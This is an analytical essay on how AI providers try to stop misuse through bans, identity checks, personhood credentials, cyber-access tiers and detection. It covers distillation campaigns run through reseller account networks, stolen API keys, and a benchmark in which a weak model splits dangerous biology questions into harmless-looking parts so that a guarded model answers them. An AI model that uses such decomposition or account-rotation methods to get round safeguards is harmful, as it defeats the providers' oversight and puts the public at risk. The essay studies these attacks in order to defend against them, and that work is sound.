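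A provider could test deterrence on users whose identity it has already verified. It could remind a random half that their accounts are linked to their legal names and that the provider reports serious crimes, then count prohibited requests in both halves. Nobody would have to pass a new check, and the provider would know the same amount about both groups, so a difference would be good evidence of deterrence. The provider should also count how many people in each half stop using the service, because the reminder might drive some away. The test would miss anyone whom the original identity check had already put off, and the reminder would probably have little effect on professional criminals who verified under someone else's name.

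## Replacement accounts, resellers and the limits of bans

A person who opens a new account after every ban, or a company that runs thousands of accounts at once, is carrying out a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor appears to be many. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which dealt with computer networks with no central operator. Such a network might store copies of a file on five strangers' computers so that no single stranger can destroy it, but this protection fails if one person controls all five.

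Douceur proved that a peer-to-peer network can't rule out one attacker posing as many users without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The network could make each newcomer complete a demanding task, such as solving a computational puzzle, but someone with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can complete 1,000 tasks at once. If the network tests newcomers at different times, even an attacker with few resources can create any number of identities by reusing the same resources for each. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once the attacker controls enough members.

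An AI provider issues its own accounts and can refuse anyone, but it usually relies on phone companies, banks and email services for evidence that two customers are different people. Douceur warned that when a system depends on outsiders in this way, a seemingly unrelated change in their practices can undermine its security.

### The cost of a success

Suppose that an account costs c, the provider bans it after k attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each account then produces k × p successes on average, so a misuser who keeps replacing accounts pays about:

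**cost per success = c / (k × p)**

If an account costs $1 and allows 10 attempts before a ban, and 1% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $10. If an account costs $50, each success costs about $500. Someone who hopes to make $100 from each success would pay $10 but not $500.

A provider can double this cost by doubling the price of an account, banning people twice as fast or halving the success rate. A more expensive account deters some honest users from signing up, faster bans catch more of them by mistake, and stricter filters refuse more of their harmless requests.

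The formula leaves out the misuser's time. If each attempt takes two minutes of work by someone who could earn $15 an hour, the 100 attempts needed on average for one success cost $50 in labour, five times the $10 spent on accounts. Cheap replacement accounts therefore matter most to people who automate their attempts. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but p rises for people who learn from refusals, so later successes will cost them less.

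### What accounts cost

Many online services ask new users to enter a code from a text message, and vendors sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of one verification on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

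| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr and Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. But high prices in one country protect a service only if misusers can't register in another. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about US elections without most readers noticing where it was registered. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see an account's phone number, so an influence campaign needs local numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.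 Nobody else sees a chatbot user's phone number, so a misuser can choose the cheapest country that the provider accepts.

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications and puts the typical price across all platforms at around 50 cents. At that price, the misuser in the earlier example would pay about $5 per success. But a verification is only part of an account. If the misuser also needs a $20 subscription, c is at least $20 and a success costs more than $200.

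When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor, compared with over 90% with another. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, the first vendor's real price is nearly five times its list price. Much of the difference in success rates came from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. Anthropic already rejects internet-based numbers, so people who want fake Claude accounts probably have to buy the more expensive non-virtual ones.

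Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse. Their slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, give prices of 8.5 to 50 cents per account. Accounts without phone verification cost a tenth to a hundredth as much. The first 2,217 accounts all worked when the researchers received them, but Google disabled 68% within a month. At 10 cents per account, a buyer would pay about 31 cents for each one that lasted the month.

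During the study, the price of Google accounts fell by 30–40% as sellers exploited free internet phone services. Google's own sign-up rules hadn't become weaker, so this was the kind of outside change that Douceur had warned about. Google then restricted numbers from the phone carriers that sellers abused most, and the price recovered. When Thomas and colleagues bought another batch three months later, the share of accounts verified through one such carrier had fallen from 80% to 12%, and sellers were using some services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

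The researchers suggest that companies watch these prices for early signs that their defences are failing. That seems sensible for AI providers too, although a price can also fall because fewer people want to buy.

### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

The best-documented use of replacement accounts against an AI provider involves *distillation*, which trains one model on another's answers. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

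| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What Anthropic used to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Technical data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of other software | Technical data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
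| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of other software | Technical data, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

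The 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, but the number varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each.

The cost formula gives a very different result for distillation than for weapons requests. Claude answers most distillation requests because nothing in them looks prohibited, so p is close to 1. At $1 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $24,000, or about 0.15 cents per exchange. At $50 each, they would cost $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents per exchange. The higher price would stop a hobbyist but probably not a company that hopes to save months of research.

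Replacing accounts didn't make the developers anonymous. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, which let Anthropic link them without checking identity documents. But a provider can find such patterns only after the accounts have sent enough requests to compare, and by then the developer has collected many of the answers.

### Larger campaigns and the Chinese response

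In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). According to the letter, people linked to Alibaba and its AI lab generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If all the accounts were active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which wouldn't look unusual for a programmer. They would also equal only about 0.2% of the number of accounts Anthropic banned in that half-year, which is another reason not to measure misuse by counting bans.

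EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports more figures that Anthropic published in September. The last column gives daily averages calculated from the totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
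| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, close to the nearly 200 million reported in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). That is roughly 12 times the February total, but distillation may not have grown that much, because the February figures are undated and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns.

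The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made similar accusations against six named companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). They said the companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

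China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said distillation was a widely used technique and called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

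A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), provides some evidence independent of Anthropic. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Such papers confirm that Chinese researchers train models on answers from American ones, but not Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts.

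Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, so those who do it may have little to fear beyond losing accounts they can replace.

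Anthropic has since tried to make each account less useful to distillers. EconoTimes reports that, in early results from October, the new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. With no other change in their costs, the same amount of data would cost them 10 to 100 times as much, as if the price of an account had risen from $1 to between $10 and $100. Opening more accounts doesn't avoid this increase. Anthropic said the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

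The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could harm honest users more than a mistaken ban would, because they can appeal a ban but may never find out that they are receiving worse answers.

### Resold access in China

Many people buy resold access to use a model they can't buy directly, not to distill it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and pass each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad.

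Large companies have found other ways to get access. The Free Press Journal, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions and that the financial company Ant gave employees accounts linked to its Singapore business. These arrangements reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law. Anthropic has responded by looking for signs that accounts are in China and, reportedly, by asking for government ID when an account looks suspicious.

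Resellers can make customers harder to tell apart by spreading one customer's requests over hundreds of accounts, or by putting hundreds of customers' requests through one account. In the second case, a provider that looks at the account's history sees a mixture of essays, code and perhaps a fraudster's emails. Banning the account briefly stops all of these customers, but the reseller can move them to another one, so the fraudster may not notice the ban.

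If the provider demands an identity document, it learns at most who opened the account, and the reseller may have rented or forged the document.

### Harmless requests that add up

Filters that examine one request at a time have trouble detecting both distillation and projects split into separate requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked a chatbot to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, which honest applicants also do.

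Small clues can become strong evidence if the provider can link them. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser, and each request that person sends is one that a misuser is 1.1 times as likely to send as an honest user is. One such request raises the chance that the sender is a misuser to only about 1 in 9,000. If the clues are independent, 100 such requests from one account raise it to about 58%. If the misuser divides them equally among ten accounts, the chance for each account is only about 1 in 3,900, so the provider has little reason to investigate any of them.

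Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this problem. They generated thousands of dangerous biology questions and kept 50 that weak models got wrong, well-guarded models refused to answer, and strong models without such safeguards answered the same way. They simulated a misuser who had a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent those to the strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer.

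GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. When the weak model divided the questions up, it got 50.6% right, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 3.0% for direct questions and 46.0% for divided ones, the latter about the same as the best jailbreak. These were multiple-choice questions, so the weak model would have got some right by guessing. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

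The researchers then tested whether detectors could distinguish these requests from parts of questions that models normally answer. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard filter scored 0.60 on the divided requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

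They also tried following users over time. Each simulated user sent between 10 and 400 requests. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a model to judge together.

| Detector | Score on single requests | Score on a user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Small filter trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The history helped the larger model much more, perhaps because it was better at recognising how separate requests fitted together. But 0.86 is far too low for automatic bans. If the suspicion scores of honest users and misusers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest users would catch about 6% of misusers at 0.86 and about 1% at 0.71. False alarms also rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

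Real services might do better or worse than this. The simulated honest users all asked about potentially hazardous subjects, while most real users ask about ordinary things and should be easier to clear. But Brown and colleagues assumed the provider could trace every request to the right user through a stable identifier, such as an account. They didn't test what happens when misusers change accounts. They argue that changing accounts costs money and may look suspicious, and suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to get.

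The US agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and comparing activity across providers and cloud companies. A developer that divides its requests between Claude, GPT and Gemini may look like a small customer to each provider. Sharing data would help providers detect this, but it would also expose more about honest customers who use several services.

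### Personhood credentials

In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would give a provider a stable pseudonym for each user instead of a name. The issuer gives each person only one credential, so in Douceur's terms it is the trusted authority that certifies that two accounts belong to different people.

Requiring credentials could make bans much more effective against a lone misuser. A banned user who can now return with a 50-cent account would instead need another person's credential or one from a different issuer. The provider could also track the same pseudonym over time, which the detectors in the benchmark require.

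Large organisations would have more ways around the limit. If a provider accepted credentials from three issuers, 24,000 accounts would require at least 8,000 people. A big company could ask employees to lend their credentials, and a reseller could pay strangers for theirs. In the cost formula, c would become the price of borrowing a credential. Lenders would probably want more than 50 cents if a ban would also lock them out of the service, but people with no use for it might accept very little. Thomas and colleagues found that India and Indonesia together supplied the phone numbers for about a third of the abusive Google accounts, and thought economic inequality had helped create that trade.

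The privacy protections would limit what a provider could do after detecting misuse. The provider couldn't give the police a name, so the credential would do little to increase fear of prosecution. Because the same person has a different pseudonym at each service, someone OpenAI had banned could start again at Anthropic without either company recognising them. The companies could still compare patterns of activity, but they couldn't simply exchange lists of banned people.

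Mistaken bans would also become more serious. Many people whom a provider bans by mistake can now open another account. With a credential that works only once per service, they would be locked out until the provider corrected its mistake, so the provider would need a much better appeals process.

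## How identity checks work and whom they stop

AI providers that verify customers' identities mostly ask them to photograph a government document and then their own face, a method older than personhood credentials. Companies go through further checks.

### A document and a selfie

Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona Identities, to check individuals' identities. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card with a phone, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, expired documents and digital IDs. OpenAI has similar rules and requires a document with a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait.

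The provider or its contractor then has to confirm that the document is genuine, that the selfie matches the portrait, and that a live person took the selfie. It may also look for earlier verifications by the same person, which matters most for enforcing bans. When OpenAI introduced its check for organisations in April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). A reseller with ten helpers could therefore have verified about 40 organisations a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so the same helpers could verify ten in total.

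Persona keeps the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at them through Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own computers.

How well the check works depends on whose identity the misuser presents.

| Identity presented | What the check may catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The misuser's own | A return after a ban | Anyone without a record |
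| Forged | Flaws in the document | A good enough forgery |
| Stolen | A face that doesn't match | Checks that don't require a selfie |
| Borrowed or rented | Very little | A real person who passes and hands over the account |

Borrowed and rented identities are the hardest to detect because the document and the face are both genuine. The check establishes who held the phone when the account was verified, but not who uses the account a month later.

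Repeated attempts also help forgers. Anthropic lets people try several times because most failures come from problems such as poor lighting. Suppose an honest user has a 10% chance of failing each time and a forged document has a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, allowing three cuts the honest user's chance of being locked out from 10% to 0.1% but raises the forger's chance of getting in from 5% to about 14%.

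Most users never have to show ID. Anthropic asks for it when people want certain capabilities or as part of its routine and safety checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks users for ID and can't make exceptions. If a provider checks a random 5% of new accounts, someone who refuses and opens another account each time will need about 1.05 accounts on average to avoid the check. At 50 cents an account, that is almost no obstacle. Checking suspicious accounts works better, and requiring ID for a particular capability works better still, because opening another account doesn't get around it.

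### Age checks and dating apps

Other online services have more experience with these checks. Since July 2025, UK law has required pornography sites and some other services to check that their users are adults. Ofcom, the regulator, reported that daily VPN use more than doubled soon afterwards, then fell part of the way back. A VPN can let users avoid the check by making them appear to be in another country. This wouldn't work if a model's provider required ID in every country, although users could still switch to a different model.

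The dating app Tinder requires new users in some places to take a video selfie, which it compares with their profile photos and with faces on other accounts. Tinder's owner, Match Group, reported in October 2025 that users' exposure to "bad actors" had fallen by more than 60% and reports of them by more than 40%. These are the company's own figures, and it decided who counted as a bad actor.

Even if the figures are right, only part of the benefit would carry over to a chatbot. A romance fraudster who uses a stranger's photos fails Tinder's check because the faces don't match, but a chatbot user has no profile photo to match. Comparing faces across accounts would still help a provider recognise a banned person, but the provider would have to keep some record of every user's face.

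### Checking an organisation

A business applying to OpenAI gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. It may also have to provide official documents and show that the person applying is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official business or tax records and screen the business for legal and other risks. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number. The person applying must also show their own ID and may have to take a selfie.

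These checks stop people who have no company and people who invent one. They are less useful against a properly registered shell company, because its official record may be accurate without showing who controls the business. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. RTÉ reported that Anthropic made the change because some groups were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Enforcing this rule requires tracing ownership through every layer, and a company with a 49% Chinese stake would still pass.

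A provider can make shell companies harder to use by requiring applicants to have a track record. For one of its cybersecurity programmes, Anthropic requires small security-testing firms without a recognised accreditation to have been in business for at least a year. They must also have two certified testers and a document from recent client work. A newly created company would not qualify, but a fraudster could still buy an established firm or recruit someone who works at one.

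### Programmes for security professionals

Providers increasingly use identity checks to give some people access to abilities they restrict for everyone else. Security professionals need these abilities because defending a network can involve the same work as attacking it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which the company described as "an identity and trust-based framework", is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three.

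| Tier | Who can apply | What members get | User limit per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirmation of vulnerabilities | None by default |
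| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

Besides requiring proof of identity, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission. Even members of the Red tier need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model.

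Under the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity, if the organisation's main business is not defence against cyberattacks, or if the organisation's government may be able to force it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

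Both companies try to stop other people from using approved accounts. Individuals in Daybreak need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the login is theirs. OpenAI doesn't accept a credential stored on a phone or computer instead, because people can copy it. The key makes an account harder to steal and probably less convenient to rent out.

Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. In one case from its September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have stopped that key at least two weeks earlier. But organisations only have to attest to many of the other measures, such as background checks on staff and control of employees' devices, so Anthropic partly relies on their word.

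Checks can also go wrong on the provider's side. OpenAI removed some individuals from the Blue tier after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing they would get back in. It didn't say how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

### How many people have Mythos

Anthropic first offered its Mythos models to a very small group of partner organisations, roughly 200 by June 2026. If each had given 25 people access, the models would have had about 5,000 users.

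The group is now probably much larger. Since October, all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program have included a Mythos model. An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can qualify for the lowest tier by passing an identity check, describing their security work, and accepting the terms. Anthropic aims to decide such applications within two days, compared with two weeks for Red Team Access. The model's safeguards depend on the tier, so this researcher gets much less help with attacks than a member of the top tier.

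Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the total number of people or organisations in its programme, the share of applicants it refuses, or the number of members it has removed for misuse. Without these numbers, outsiders can judge the rules but not how strictly the companies apply them.

### Know your scientist

Banks check a customer's passport and also watch for transactions that don't fit what they know about the customer. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure. These tools can help develop medicines but might also help design a pathogen.

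Their main argument is that filters can't reliably recognise a dangerous biological design. A filter can compare a new sequence with those of known pathogens, but it will miss a harmful one that resembles none of them. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is still too difficult. They therefore want the company hosting the tool to put more weight on who is using it, through three tiers of checks:

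1. Researchers apply through a university, company laboratory or other research institution. The institution confirms their identity and purpose and vouches for them. The host decides which institutions to trust and refuses people on government exclusion lists, such as sanctions lists.
2. The host screens what the tool produces. If a result looks dangerous and doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose, the host can freeze it until a person has reviewed it.
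3. The host follows each user over time and looks for patterns that don't fit the stated purpose. Only a person can decide to suspend someone.

The second tier still relies on filters that the paper considers inadequate, but a user's stated purpose makes the filters' results more informative. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser, and half of misusers produce a sequence resembling part of a virus. If 20% of honest vaccine researchers also produce one, a user who claims to be a vaccine researcher and produces such a sequence has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being a misuser. If just 0.1% of honest researchers who study mitochondria (the parts of cells that release energy) produce one, the chance is about 1 in 21 for a user who claims to study mitochondria and produces such a sequence.

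This advantage disappears if misusers can claim to be vaccine researchers, so the system depends on the institution checking the claim. A university can do that better than a software company because it knows whether someone has a laboratory and a grant, but it may hesitate to investigate a productive professor. To hold institutions responsible, Feldman and colleagues would withdraw access from those that repeatedly vouch for people who misuse the tools. Withdrawing access from a large university could cut off thousands of honest researchers, so a host might be reluctant to do it.

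The proposal would probably stop an outsider with no scientific connections. It would be less effective against a trained scientist with a job and a plausible project, who may also be more capable of making a weapon. The third tier might catch this person, but the proposal doesn't include a test of how often it would. The proposal also gives hosts no control over tools that people can download and run themselves.

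Feldman and colleagues think honest users would lose little, because most protein designs are useless without laboratory work, which usually requires an institution anyway. Institutions could also sponsor independent researchers. This argument is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, as the paper acknowledges, because most of its users have no institution to vouch for them and don't need one.

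The paper also recommends that hosts share lists of people they have excluded. This would keep a banned user from moving to another service, which personhood credentials would still allow. But a scientist banned by mistake would also lose access to every service that shares the lists.

### Have verified users misused Mythos?

Anthropic's September report describes only one case of misuse involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it was distillation. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either model, even though anyone could sign up for Fable without vetting. The company credits the models' safeguards, and comparing the two models provides no evidence that restricting access through identity checks made a difference.

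Misusers also had little time to use Fable 5. It came out in June and was offline for most of that month, so it was available for only about nine of the 39 weeks the report covers, from December 2025 to August 2026. Some operations that began in August may have been discovered after the report was finished.

Mythos was available for longer but had few users. Suppose it had 5,000 users and identity checks had no effect, so that 1 in 10,000 was a misuser, as in the earlier example of an open service. The expected number of misusers would be 0.5, and the chance of having none would be 61%. If the checks kept out 90% of misusers, that chance would rise to 95%. Finding no misusers is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the checks work very well as if they do nothing.

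Even that may overstate how well the checks work, because it assumes that Anthropic would have detected any misuse. A skilled employee of a security company might be especially hard to catch, since attacking computers can be part of the job.

A fairer test would compare verified and unverified users of the same model with the same safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI could get close to this by requiring ID from randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then counting misuse attempts per user in each group. They would also have to count the people who left rather than show ID, because some of them would be misusers who would probably go elsewhere.

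### Privacy and people without papers

Identity checks create a collection of documents and face images that criminals would like to steal. Users can easily change a leaked password, but replacing a passport takes more effort and they can't replace their face. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos. Many of them had sent their IDs to appeal decisions about their age.

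Depending on the method, the stored data can include a scan of the ID, a photo or video of the user and a "facial geometry template", a set of measurements for recognising their face. Techzine notes that some jurisdictions treat these templates as biometric data. Using Persona leaves one fewer copy at Anthropic for thieves to steal, but Persona becomes a more attractive target if many companies use it. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on identity data or share it for marketing, though it may have to disclose the data under a valid legal demand.

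Identity checks can harm privacy even if no data leaks. A person who asks a chatbot about an abortion, a debt or an abusive partner may not want a company to be able to link the conversation to their passport, and some people will stop asking. Providers could reduce this problem by requiring ID only for risky capabilities, which most people never need.

Others are willing to be checked but can't pass. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. Anthropic and OpenAI also reject temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences, which excludes some people who do have official proof. Refugees and people who recently lost their documents are probably among those excluded.

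The consequences of failing a check depend on what it controls. Someone who fails OpenAI's verification can usually keep the access they already had, but OpenAI doesn't let its staff override the result or explain it in detail. Anthropic offers several attempts, a help form and a separate appeal for people it has banned.

### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was concerned about the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found.

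Techzine reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were. The company therefore couldn't carry out the order selectively and suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic complied but disagreed that the flaw justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

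Checking everyone's ID wouldn't have solved the problem. Gizmodo pointed out that a driving licence, the document many Americans would use, doesn't show citizenship in most states. Anthropic would have needed passports or birth certificates, which many citizens don't have readily available. Some people suspected that the company's new rules on identity checks were meant to enforce the order, but one of its engineers said the rules were unrelated to it and affected only a small subset of users.

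The restrictions ended after 19 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new filter against the reported jailbreak. The order had responded to a weakness in a filter by restricting foreigners, although an American could have exploited the weakness just as easily. Nationality is a poor guide to intentions. It might be a slightly better guide to whether a hostile government could put pressure on someone, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

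RUSI is mainly concerned that a few people increasingly decide who may use these models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders can't see. RUSI also warns that the order showed allied countries they could lose a leading model overnight, and that some may rely more on models with downloadable weights, including Chinese ones. If so, an order intended to keep a capability under US control would increase the use of models that no provider can monitor or switch off.

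### Russian passports in October 2026

In October, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they completed an identity check. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), from Meduza, a Russian news site that publishes in exile, describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. He had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Claude is available in New Zealand but not in Russia. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

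Anthropic's rules bar people who are physically in an unsupported country, companies registered or controlled there, and those companies' employees, wherever they live, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). They don't exclude anyone for being Russian. A Russian in New Zealand who works remotely for a Moscow firm would break the rules by using Claude, but one who works for a New Zealand firm wouldn't, and a passport doesn't distinguish between them.

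If the bans followed within moments of the upload, the document probably contributed to them. But other factors might have contributed too, such as an earlier login from Russia. People who passed with a Russian passport also had little reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show what share of those who submitted one were banned. Some people passed with Chinese passports, although China is also unsupported.

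A user in Georgia published a message, apparently from Anthropic, that referred to "a large number of signals" of policy violations and said staff had reviewed them. The message didn't identify a violation. Immediate bans would have left almost no time for such a review, unless it happened before the identity check.

Meduza reported that Anthropic hadn't commented on the complaints by 29 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't addressed them publicly and that nobody had independently verified nationality as the cause. In June, Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. By November, Anthropic had replaced the list with a general statement that mentions repeated violations of its policies, which gives a wrongly banned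 user less information to use in an appeal.

The bans may also make misuse harder to detect. A programmer who loses an account because of a passport still wants to use Claude, and resellers don't ask for one. Each honest customer who moves to a reseller adds ordinary requests to its shared accounts, which makes fraudsters' requests on the same accounts harder to spot.

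## How misuse enters through business customers

Unlike the user of a free account, a verified business signs a contract with the AI provider, names an administrator whom the provider can contact, and builds up a payment history that makes unusual spending easier to spot. There are also far fewer businesses than consumers, so the provider can examine each one more closely.

A business also has more to lose from a ban. In the earlier example, a ban cost a consumer $20, but it might cost a company $2 million if its main product depends on the model. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200,000 even without legal action, which should deter most companies from misusing the model for a small gain.

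However, the person sending the requests may not be acting for the company. They may be a thief with the company's API key, an employee pursuing a private scheme, or a member of the public using the company's product. That person would lose very little from a ban that would cost the company $2 million.

### Stolen keys

An API key works for anyone who has it. When a thief uses a company's key, the provider attributes the requests to the company, which it has already checked. The provider can link the thief's requests to each other, but it also links them to the company's legitimate requests. If the company cancels the key, the thief can switch to a key stolen from any other customer.

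Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) the thieves use. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the first cases to May 2024 and describes an organised underground market by early 2026. Morin works for Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, but Google has since reported a similar market.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated at banks, shops, and technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that the total sometimes reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

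Several victims had never used AI models through their cloud accounts until the thieves turned the service on, as Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Such a company is unlikely to be watching for misuse of a service it doesn't know it has. The provider also has no past activity to compare with the thieves' requests.

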